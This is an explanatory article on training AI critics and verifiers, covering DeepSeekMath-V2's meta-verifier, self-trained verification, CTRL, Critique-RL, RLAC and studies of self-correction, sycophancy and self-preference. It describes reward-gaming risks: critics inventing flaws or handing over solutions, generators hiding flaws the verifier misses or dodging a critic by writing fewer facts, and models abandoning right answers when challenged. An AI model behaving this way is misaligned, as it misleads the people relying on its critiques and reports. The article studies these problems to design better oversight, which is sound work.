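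A very small experiment in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) hints at a similar effect with actual critiques. Four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely only because the critique showed them all the same selection of problems. With one paper and four raters, the closer agreement may also be chance.

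People are not always so easily misled, particularly when they hear both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges followed AI debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief. The human judges corrected themselves, while weaker AI models in the same role did not. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to expose a false objection, whereas someone reading a single critique has to notice the mistake alone.

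## Can critics be trained without human ratings?

People who rate critiques overlook flaws, disagree with one another and sometimes believe in flaws that do not exist. As models take on harder work, finding people who can judge that work also becomes more expensive. Several projects have therefore replaced the rater with a stronger model, a second critic, a known solution or the result of acting on the critique.

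The simplest option is to copy a stronger model. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to reasoning questions, explain each score, suggest a change and rewrite the answer. They kept an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the same score, then trained small open models on the roughly 1.2 million examples that remained. The critic's rewrites improved 73% of answers and made about 7% worse, but these results were judged by GPT-5, which had also generated the training examples. The filter compared only scores, so a false explanation of a correct score could stay in the training data. A critic trained by imitation is also unlikely to learn about flaws its teachers miss.

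### Checking whether the reported flaws exist

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, includes a critic of mathematical proofs. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scored 0. The verifier reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives a score s′. If the mathematician's score was s, and the response follows the required format, the verifier earns

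score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

Since this formula ignores the list of flaws, mathematicians also scored a set of the verifier's critiques, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores. It gives a critique 0 if all the flaws named are invented, and 0.5 if some are real and some are not. If they are all real, the critique scores 1, as long as it is accurately worded and its score for the proof fits the flaws it names. The verifier's reward then becomes

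reward = score reward × meta-verifier's score

Suppose a proof divides by x − y without dealing with the case x = y, and is otherwise sound. The mathematician gives it 0.5. If the meta-verifier makes no mistakes, four possible critiques earn these rewards:

| What the verifier writes | s′ | Score reward | Meta-verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case x = y is missing | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
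| The case x = y is missing, and the induction fails (it does not) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The induction fails (it does not) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| There are no flaws | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With the score reward alone, the first three critiques would all earn 1. Multiplying by the meta-verifier's score removes the reward for the purely invented flaw.

The last row of the table follows from an explicit instruction for the meta-verifier to accept a critique that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. Meta-verification therefore improves precision and leaves recall to the score reward. This suits the reward's purpose, since the verifier already loses reward for a wrong s′. But if a proof has three fatal errors, a verifier that gives it 0 gets the same reward whether it identifies one of them or all three.

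With the new reward, the average quality of the critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. However, this improvement was measured by the meta-verifier, and the verifier had already been trained to get high ratings from it. New scores from mathematicians would have been stronger evidence that the verifier was reporting fewer nonexistent flaws.

"Meta-verification" also refers to a stricter arrangement. When Kong and colleagues trained a proof checker, the judge compared each critique with the error an expert had recorded for that proof, so a critique that missed the error could lose reward directly. Most projects use neither arrangement. *Counsel* (2026), which introduces a dataset of human assessments of critiques, notes that many training methods have AI judges write critiques but reward only the final judgement.

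### Rewarding a generator for admitting its errors

Because their generator tended to pass its own flawed proofs, Shao and colleagues had it write an assessment after each proof, in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (score reward × meta-verifier's score)

Here the trained verifier supplies the proof score, and the score reward measures how close the generator's score for its own proof comes to the verifier's. If the meta-verifier accepts every assessment, the rewards are:

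| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's assessment of it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Names the minor flaw, scores it 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Correct | 0.50 |
| 0 | Names the fatal flaw, scores it 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Correct | 0 |

The generator earns 0.24 for admitting a fatal flaw and nothing for denying it. It earns much more for repairing the flaw before answering, so it has an incentive to look for errors first. But it has no incentive to admit a flaw that the verifier misses, because it would earn the full reward for claiming the proof is correct and lose up to 0.24 for admitting the flaw.

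The generator's assessments of its own proofs became useful. When it made 32 attempts at a problem and picked the proof it rated highest, the verifier scored that proof well above the average attempt. On contest problems that the system did not fully solve, its assessments typically identified real faults in its proofs.

### Replacing the people who label proofs

As the generator improved, the verifier needed labelled examples of its newer and subtler errors. Shao and colleagues first gave the mathematicians several of the verifier's critiques to work from, and then automated the labelling:

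1. The verifier critiques the same proof n times.
2. For each critique that reports a flaw, the system makes m checks of whether the flaw is real. The critique counts as valid if most of the checks agree.
3. If at least k valid critiques give the proof the lowest score that any critique gave it, this score becomes the label.
4. If no critique reports a flaw that survives checking, the label is 1.
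5. In any other case, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Repetition helps because a verifier that usually misses a flaw may detect it occasionally. If it has a 10% chance of detecting the flaw on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, at least one of 32 attempts will succeed about 97% of the time. Checking a reported flaw is also easier than finding one, so meta-verification can be fairly reliable even when a single critique is not.

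If the verifier can't recognise a flaw at all, 32 attempts are no better than one. The system labels the proof correct, which trains the next verifier to accept that kind of reasoning. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, and the system replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The method still depended on experts, who had scored the first proofs and the critiques that trained the meta-verifier, but it no longer needed more of their work for each new batch of proofs.

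For the hardest contests, the system kept a pool of proofs for each problem, starting with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each proof. It repeatedly revised the best proofs, using critiques that had found faults, until one passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds were over. Experts then marked the proofs, so the scores did not depend on the verifier alone. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results were strong for late 2025, though later systems have surpassed them.

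### Learning from a critic that has seen the solution

A model that can't find the flaw in a solution may find it easily when also given a correct solution, because it then only has to find where the two differ. In May 2026, Wu and Raghunathan used this to train a critic without any ratings of critiques, a method they call self-trained verification.

The same model plays two parts. The teacher sees the problem, the flawed attempt and the reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a critique, and for each word it writes, the teacher gives its own probabilities for what the next word should be. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A second term rewards the student for a correct verdict, so the quantity that training minimises is

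loss = D(student, teacher) + λ × verdict loss

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match (Wu and Raghunathan use the Jensen–Shannon divergence). λ sets how much the verdict matters. Once trained, the student works without reference solutions.

It matters that the student writes the critiques during training. Wu and Raghunathan also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's critiques, but it brought no improvement. They suspect that a student trained this way soon writes something the teacher would not have written, and has never learned how to continue from there.

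One example problem asks for the limit, rounded down, of a sequence that starts with the numbers 1 to 2020, after which each term is the average of the previous 2020 terms. The generator took the plain average of the first 2020 terms and answered 1010. This is wrong because the later terms stay in the averaging window longer and so count more. Weighting each term by its position gives the right answer, 1347. The untrained critic accepted 1010. The trained critic rejected it and pointed to the assumption that the limit is the average of the first 2020 terms, but didn't say what the limit should be.

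In another example, the trained critic correctly rejected a solution to a problem about a watch that loses time. But it called the solution's figure of 140 elapsed hours incorrect, then calculated the correct figure as 140 hours. Training evidently doesn't remove every false reason from critiques that reach the correct verdict.

### What the trained critic achieved

Wu and Raghunathan tested the critic in a loop of up to 20 revisions, using mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solved and others that it had failed in all 32 attempts. On the rarely solved problems, the final success rate was 27.4% with the trained critic and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the problems Qwen3-8B had always failed, the rate reached 5.5% with the trained critic, which improved on the untrained critic by at most about a factor of two.

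The improvement was much larger on science questions from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Generator and critic | Hardest questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with untrained critic | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with trained critic | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 8.0 | 23.6 |

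Qwen3-8B with the trained critic beat a model about 30 times its size, but it could revise its answers up to 20 times, while the larger model answered without a critic. The comparison with the untrained critic is fairer because revision could run equally long with either critic. On the mathematics problems, Wu and Raghunathan also compared revision with best-of-N sampling using the same amount of computation. Revision did better with two of their three generators, so the critiques helped by more than rejecting answers until a good one turned up. The exception was a generator trained only to answer at the first attempt, which had never learned to use feedback.

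A smaller critic can work almost as well. With a trained 4-billion-parameter critic, the 8-billion-parameter generator scored 26.4% on the hard mathematics problems, slightly less than with the 8-billion-parameter critic.

The critic then helped train a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The generator revised its solutions in response to the critiques and earned a reward only if its final answer matched the answer key, so it gained nothing by persuading the critic to accept a wrong answer. Its first attempts, made without any critic, improved from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Continuing the ordinary training with the same amount of computation brought no improvement.

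Most of this gain did not depend on the trained critic, however. When the generator practised on critiques it wrote itself, with no reference solution at any stage, its success rate on first attempts rose from 23.7% to 29.8% across both groups of problems. With the trained critic, it reached 31.2%. The trained critic helped more after 20 rounds of revision, when the success rate was 43.3% with it and 39.4% with self-written critiques.

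Research on a related kind of training gives more reason for caution about reference solutions. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) trained generators to match a copy of themselves that had seen a solution. With Qwen models, much of the improvement also appeared when the copy saw no solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that the student can learn shortcuts that depend on information it won't have later. A critic, for example, might learn to sound as if it has read the answer. In one of Wu and Raghunathan's examples, the critic correctly rejects a geometry solution and adds that the right approach uses coordinate geometry and vector analysis, but does none of that analysis. This may be ordinary vagueness, but a teacher that could see the solution could write the same sentence with good reason.

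Nobody has to rate or write critiques for this method, but it does need reference solutions to the training problems. People have already published many of these for school and contest mathematics, while open research problems have none. Partly for that reason, Shao and colleagues set out to train a verifier that could work without reference solutions. Wu and Raghunathan's critic can also be used on open problems if what it learned from solved ones carries over.

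### Why meta-verification worked in one study and not the other

Wu and Raghunathan also tried meta-verification. They did not have DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they used GPT-5.2 to grade their critic's feedback and added the grade to the reward. This had little effect on the results of the revision loop.

The two results could both be correct, because the studies measured different things. Shao and colleagues reported that the critiques improved while the accuracy of the scores did not change. Wu and Raghunathan reported how many problems the generator eventually solved. If a critic stopped inventing flaws but still accepted as many wrong solutions, its critiques would improve, but the generator might solve about the same number of problems.

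The critics may also have had different weaknesses. Shao and colleagues worried about false complaints and built their meta-verifier to catch them. Several of Wu and Raghunathan's published examples show an untrained critic finding no errors in a wrong solution. If GPT-5.2 followed a rule like DeepSeek's, it would have given those critiques full marks. A reference solution helps in these cases because it lets the teacher see that something is wrong with a plausible-looking solution.

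The meta-verifiers and the models also differed between the studies, which could matter. DeepSeek's meta-verifier was trained on experts' scores of critiques from the same verifier, whereas GPT-5.2 was a general model used in that role. DeepSeek's verifier was also far larger than Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen critiques that a model already writes occasionally, and a small model may rarely write a good one for problems it almost never solves. In self-trained verification, the teacher guides the student at every word, even when all the student's critiques are bad.

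Nobody has separated these explanations by experiment. The most informative test would be to train the same verifier with each method on the same proofs and have experts judge the critiques. For now, the negative result shows that a strong general model is not always an adequate replacement for a meta-verifier trained on expert judgements, but it is weak evidence against DeepSeek's method as a whole.

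### Paying the critic when the revision succeeds

A developer can judge a critique by the quality of the work revised in response to it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for competition programming with a method called CTRL. The critic comments on a program, and a fixed generator model revises it. The critic earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all of the problem's tests and 0 if it doesn't, and training maximises the average reward.

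At first, very few critiques lead to a working program, so the critic would rarely receive a reward. Xie and colleagues therefore began by showing the model the test results, including the error message and the failing case, while it wrote critiques. They then trained it to write similar critiques without seeing the results, and after that applied reinforcement learning. Nobody rated the critiques, but people had written the 18,820 programming problems and their tests.

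To be useful in a loop, a critic has to repair wrong programs without spoiling right ones. If a share p of the programs are right, a share a of those stay right after revision, and a share b of the wrong ones become right, then the next round starts with

new p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Xie and colleagues simulated a strong critic with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. Starting from 10% correct programs, one revision raises the share to 36%, and by the formula it levels off at 75%. With a weak critic (a = 0.7 and b = 0.15), one revision raises the share to 20.5%, and it levels off at 33%. The weak critic reaches its limit early because it soon breaks as many programs as it fixes.

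In the experiment, the generator Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.9% of problems from the CodeContests benchmark alone and 8.4% with its own critiques, before any training in critique. The first stage of training left the figure at 8.4%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 11.8% after one revision and 16.2% after five. It also reduced the share of programs that a single revision changed from right to wrong, from 3.0% to 0.9%. The gains were smaller on two easier benchmarks, where five rounds of revision added about three percentage points on one and one point on the other.

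Revised programs also ran out of time more often than the originals did, at 16.6% compared with 10.5% on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because the critic encourages more comprehensive solutions, which take longer to run.

### A critic that hands over the answer

The reward for a successful revision doesn't require the critic to find a flaw. A critic could ignore the program, solve the problem itself and write out the solution as its "critique". The generator would copy it, the tests would pass, and the critic would earn R = 1. A person reading the critique wouldn't learn what was wrong with the original program. Such a critic is a second generator, and it can help only with problems it can solve.

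Xie and colleagues' results give weak evidence both for and against the possibility that their critic simply supplies its own solutions. Their critic led to more extensive rewrites, with an average similarity of 0.31 between the old and new programs, compared with 0.48 for self-critique. They take this to mean that the critic recommends major changes when a program needs them, but a critic that supplied its own solutions would have the same effect. However, the critic also helped GPT-4o, which was much better at these problems than the model the critic was built from, raising its success rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5% after five revisions. A critic that could only supply its own solutions would probably have helped less. On LiveCodeBench, though, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained model.

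Some later projects try to block the shortcut. *RealCritic* (2025), a test of critiques in mathematics, has a model disqualify any response that solves the problem before criticising, or that names an error and then works around it with a fresh solution. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses critiques to train a generator. In one version of its method, a filter removes any reported error whose explanation contains the reference answer, unless the answer was already in the student's solution. Filters like this can stop a critic from stating the answer, but the critic could still give a hint that makes it obvious. How much a critic should reveal depends partly on the purpose of the critique, since a good critique often tells the reader how to fix the problem.

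### A critic that learns a habit instead of judgement

A reward for successful revision can also teach a critic to be generally timid or generally meddlesome. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics on school mathematics with three rewards:

- 1 if the revised answer is right, otherwise 0.
- The same reward minus 1 if the original answer was already right.
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

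With the first two rewards, the critics became too cautious. They seldom spoiled a right answer, but they didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. With the third, they corrected more answers and also spoiled more.

For example, suppose a critic is 75% sure that an answer is right. Suppose also that recommending a change would fix a wrong answer 20% of the time and spoil a right one 20% of the time. Under the first reward, recommending a change gains 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 on average and loses 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so leaving the answer alone is better. The second reward leads to the same choice, because the amount it subtracts doesn't depend on what the critic writes. Under the third, the gain is still 0.05, but the loss falls to 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.03, so recommending a change is better. Knowing which answers are wrong would bring a higher reward in all three cases, but a general habit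 of recommending changes, or of not recommending them, is probably easier to learn.

Xi and colleagues fixed much of this by training judgement first. In the first stage, the critic got one point for each correct verdict. In the second, it got one point for a successful revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the generator Qwen2.5-7B solved 45.7% alone, 53.9% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. Verdict accuracy rose from 71.4% to 85.2%. Both kinds of reward came from an answer key, so nobody had to label critiques. But neither stage checks whether the flaw the critic describes is real, so the critic can still get full reward for a false reason that happens to prompt a good revision.

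### Paying for the change that the critique asked for

For essays and research reports, which have no answer key, Kim and colleagues reward the critic only for changes its critique suggested. A judge, the open model gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision together. It assesses whether the critique names a real and important weakness, whether the generator followed the critique, whether that aspect of the draft improved, and whether the critique and revision adhered to the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward.

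The critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the same generator revises the draft once for each critique. Training compares the scores of the four revisions. Since the draft and the generator are the same every time, a consistently higher score should be due to the critique.

To see whether this reward was better than simpler ones, Kim and colleagues trained two other critics. One earned its reward for critiques that looked good to the judge, and the other for revisions that were better than the draft. These are the results on WritingBench, a writing benchmark on which the generator scored 72.3 before any revision or training:

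| Critic | Gain from one revision | Generator's score after training on the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, without training as a critic | 1.5 | 75.4 |
| Rewarded for the critique alone | 1.9 | 75.2 |
| Rewarded for the improvement alone | 2.1 | 75.6 |
| Rewarded for the intended change | 2.8 | 76.0 |

The trained critics had only 8 billion parameters. The reward for the intended change worked best, but it beat the other two rewards by less than a point, both in a single revision and after the generator had trained on the revisions. The critic also became somewhat specialised to the model it was trained to help. When Kim and colleagues trained one to help the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and then used it with the same Qwen3-8B generator, the generator reached only 74.6.

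A critic trained this way could learn the judge's preferences, because one AI model decides whether the weakness is real, whether the generator followed the advice and whether the text improved. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 800 of the revisions separately and chose the same best critique for 89.5% of the drafts, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one model. The two models could still prefer the same style. A small human check also supports the result. By majority vote, three students preferred the generator trained with the new critic on 35 of 49 writing prompts and the one trained with the untrained gpt-oss-120B critic on 7, with 7 ties.

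Training a critic this way also creates an incentive to point out weaknesses that its generator can easily fix. If an essay's central argument fails and its introduction is dull, the critic may get a higher reward for mentioning the introduction.

### Paying for a flaw that an outside check confirms

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, rewards the critic for a proven flaw, whether or not anyone can fix it. The method was applied to short biographies and computer programs. A generator writes the biography or program, and the critic picks one claim that is probably false or one test that the program will probably fail. An outside check then determines whether the critic is right. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

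The method relies on the fact that work is fully correct only if it passes its most difficult check. Let R(a, c) be 1 if the work a passes the check c, and 0 if it fails. Training then aims for

max over generators, min over critics: average of R(a, c)

In RLAC, the critic is trained to pick a check that the work will fail, and the generator is trained to produce work that passes any check the critic might pick. If the critic were perfect, running that one check would be as good as checking everything. A real critic may miss some flaws, but the method needs far fewer checks. RLAC raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%, using about 77,000 checks against Wikipedia. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with about 439,000 checks. On programming, RLAC raised one model's average score across several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2,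 while a method that ran far more tests reached 52.3.

Wu and colleagues also tested what happens if the check is unreliable or the critic stops learning. These are averages for biographies by the smaller Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Check replaced with random answers | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Critic kept fixed | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
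| Critic trained alongside the generator | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Random answers removed the whole benefit. The generator partly got past the fixed critic by writing fewer facts, so that critic seems to do best when judged only by the share of facts that are correct. In programming, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds, but stayed above 39% for a critic that kept training.

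Because an outside check confirms each flaw, RLAC doesn't reward the critic for inventing flaws or handing over an answer. But it does reward choosing whichever flaw is easiest to prove. The critic gets the same reward for finding a wrong birth year as for finding a false accusation of a crime, and a biography that misleads by omission may contain no false claim to find. A critic of research would have the same difficulty with a badly chosen question or an unconvincing interpretation, because no database or test can confirm either flaw.

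RLAC still needs people to build the check, in this case Wikipedia and the software that compares claims with it. The check can also be an experiment. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a critic to judge ideas for machine-learning systems, first on about 11,000 critiques written by Gemini and then on 15,500 examples, each labelled by running the ideas as experiments. The accuracy of a model with 9 billion parameters rose from 49.9% to 62.4% after the first stage and 66.7% after the second, which still left a third of the ideas misjudged. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.3% without this training.

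## Can a model find and fix its own mistakes without outside help?

The simplest critic is the model that wrote the answer, prompted to review it. *Self-Refine* (2023) describes how one model can critique and revise its own answers in a loop, using a separate prompt for each step and no extra training. In one example, the model replies to someone interested in playing table tennis, criticises its reply for giving no information about the game, and writes a more engaging one.

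The method seemed to work. When a model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given words, the method raised the share of words included from 44% to 67%. But in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct an answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. They studied *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model revises its answer without information from tests, tools, people or other models. On reasoning problems, this usually made the answers worse.

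### Gains that came from the answer key

Earlier experiments had reported large improvements on similar problems. Huang and colleagues found that those experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop. The model kept revising as long as its answer was wrong, and the loop ended as soon as the answer was right, so the model never had a chance to spoil a right answer. They ran up to two rounds of revision with the key and without it. These are the percentages of right answers:

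| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping by the answer key | Revised twice, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Random guessing also raises scores if the guessing stops once an answer matches the answer key. The common-sense questions have five options, so after a wrong first answer, a program that picked at random among the options it had not yet tried would find the right one within two retries half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, which is most of the improvement in the table.

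The wording of the prompt partly explains why GPT-3.5's performance collapsed on common-sense questions. The instruction to "find problems with your answer" implied that there were some. In one mathematics problem, a man eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the task is to work out what he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When instructed to find problems, it reported a mistake, halved the number of days and changed its answer to $37.50.

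More neutral prompts did less harm to the better models. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its mathematics score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question out of 200. With the same prompt, the score of Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds. For the strongest models of 2023, the evidence that self-correction didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Later experiments have tried to avoid suggesting to the model whether its answer is right. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) instructs its critic not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific mistake in fact or logic.

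### Comparisons at equal cost

Self-correction also uses more computation than a single answer, so a fair test compares it with a simpler method that uses the same amount. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers to school mathematics problems and reconsidered their own. After two rounds of discussion and nine responses in total, the method solved 83.0% of the problems, compared with 76.7% for a single response. But a majority vote among nine independent responses solved 88.2%. The discussion had helped mainly by combining several attempts, which majority voting did more effectively.

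The feedback prompt can also be written more carefully than the first prompt. In the task of writing a text with 20 to 30 given words, the original first prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all of them, while the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the words. GPT-3.5's first attempts then included 81.8% of them, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

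Saunders and colleagues had already encountered the problem of extra computation in 2022, with models they had trained to write and revise summaries. Their larger models revised better with a critique than without one, but only if the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful, which took more computation. Writing eight revisions without any critique and keeping the one the model judged least likely to contain flaws seemed to work better still. The measurements were noisy, and the smaller models gained little or nothing from either method.

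A trained critic can pass this kind of test, as Wu and Raghunathan's did with most of their generators.

### Mistakes the model does not notice

A model can fail at self-correction because it doesn't notice a mistake, doesn't correct a mistake it could correct, or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested noticing and correcting separately. The researchers had Google's PaLM 2 write step-by-step solutions to puzzles, and labelled the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. For example, when PaLM 2 had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically, its fourth step left out "hypochlorite". People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly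 said there was none, in 52.9% of solutions, while PaLM 2 did so in less than 25%.

The team then gave PaLM 2 the location of the first mistake. The model wrote that step again, until it differed from the original or the attempts ran out, and continued from there. As a control, they repeated this with a location chosen at random:

| Puzzle | Wrong answers corrected, true location (%) | Wrong answers corrected, random location (%) | Right answers lost, true location (%) |
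|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Completing brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Knowing the mistake's location clearly helped, so difficulty finding mistakes was part of the problem. But most wrong answers stayed wrong even after the model had rewritten the faulty step. A method like this can also make results worse when the model is usually right. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the puzzles about shuffled objects, it would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

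The mistake locations came from labels, which a user wouldn't have. Simulations suggested that for most of the puzzles, revision would fix more than it broke once a critic located about 60% to 70% of mistakes. A small model trained on four kinds of puzzle and tested on the fifth usually located mistakes better than a prompted PaLM 2, but it didn't reach that accuracy.

Better generators may not be better at correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one did. It suggests this is because strong models make "deeper" errors, which resist correction. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more errors from strong generators, which is consistent with this explanation.

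### Mistakes it could correct but leaves standing

A model that leaves a mistake in its answer may be unable to recognise it, or may simply carry on. To tell these apart, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake in two places. If the question is what 1 + 1 equals, one version has the model continue from an answer of its own that already reads "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains that sentence and the model replies to it. Tsui then calculates

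blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own answer / share corrected in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is the user's and 20% of the time when the mistake is its own, its blind spot is 75%, because its accuracy is three quarters lower. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without lengthy reasoning.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced this blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the mistakes in its own answers without the extra word and 86.8% with it. Tsui blames the examples used in fine-tuning, most of which are polished answers that contain no corrections. Training one 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though hardly any of the examples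 were about mathematics.

The 64.5% figure is for planted errors and is weak evidence of how often models miss their own. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This suggests that the models could correct at least that share of these errors, but they may be unable to recognise most of the rest wherever they appear.

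The experiment can't separate the effect of who made the mistake from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it can naturally stop after writing "The answer is 3". The result is useful to developers of critics because a separate request for a critique usually presents the finished work in a new message, where these models corrected mistakes more readily.

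### Right answers it gives up

Asking a model to check its answer can also pressure it to change that answer. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, had ten models answer questions with a fixed set of possible answers and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

Accuracy fell by 8.1 points after the challenge "Are you sure?" and by 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" A model could reasonably give the second challenge some weight, since a person who disagrees may know better, but accuracy fell even after the first, which offers no evidence of a mistake.

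All ten models were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, so their changes did reflect some ability to recognise errors. They still lost accuracy because most of their first answers were right. GPT-4 started with 88.4% right. It changed about 10% of its right answers, which lowered its accuracy by roughly 9 points. It also changed about 30% of its wrong answers, but only 11.6% of its answers were wrong, so those changes could have raised its accuracy by at most 3.5 points.

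Laban and colleagues trained one small model on artificial conversations of this kind, which reduced its loss of accuracy by about 60%.

### Does a model go easier on its own work?

When DeepSeek's generator accepted its own flawed proofs, it might have been favouring its own work, or it might have been unable to detect such flaws in any proof. The first would be *self-preference*, which means that a model rates its own outputs higher than their quality deserves. Self-preference is hard to measure because a good model's outputs are often better than the ones they are compared with.

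Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compared each judge's choices with the majority view of three unrelated models. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of cases, while Llama preferred Qwen's in 50.0%. The three outside models preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5% of cases, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself, although a comparison with Llama's choices alone would have suggested a slight bias in its own favour. Other models chose their own answers too often, by 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for the much larger Qwen2.5-14B, which suggested that larger models are fairer judges. Rewriting all the answers in one style reduced this excess for several models. The outside models were an imperfect standard because they agreed with people on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

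An incompetent judge can produce the same result without any bias. Suppose a weak model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it chooses by tossing a coin. It will pick its own answers 50% of the time, which is 42 points more than they deserve.

In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), introduced a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the judge chose its own anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured how often the judge chose that. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

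self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

They repeated four earlier studies with this control, covering 37,448 comparisons. The judges' general difficulty with these questions explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method would have measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Qwen2.5-0.5B behaved almost exactly like the coin-tossing judge. On one test, it chose its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and other models' worse answers 50.0% of the time.

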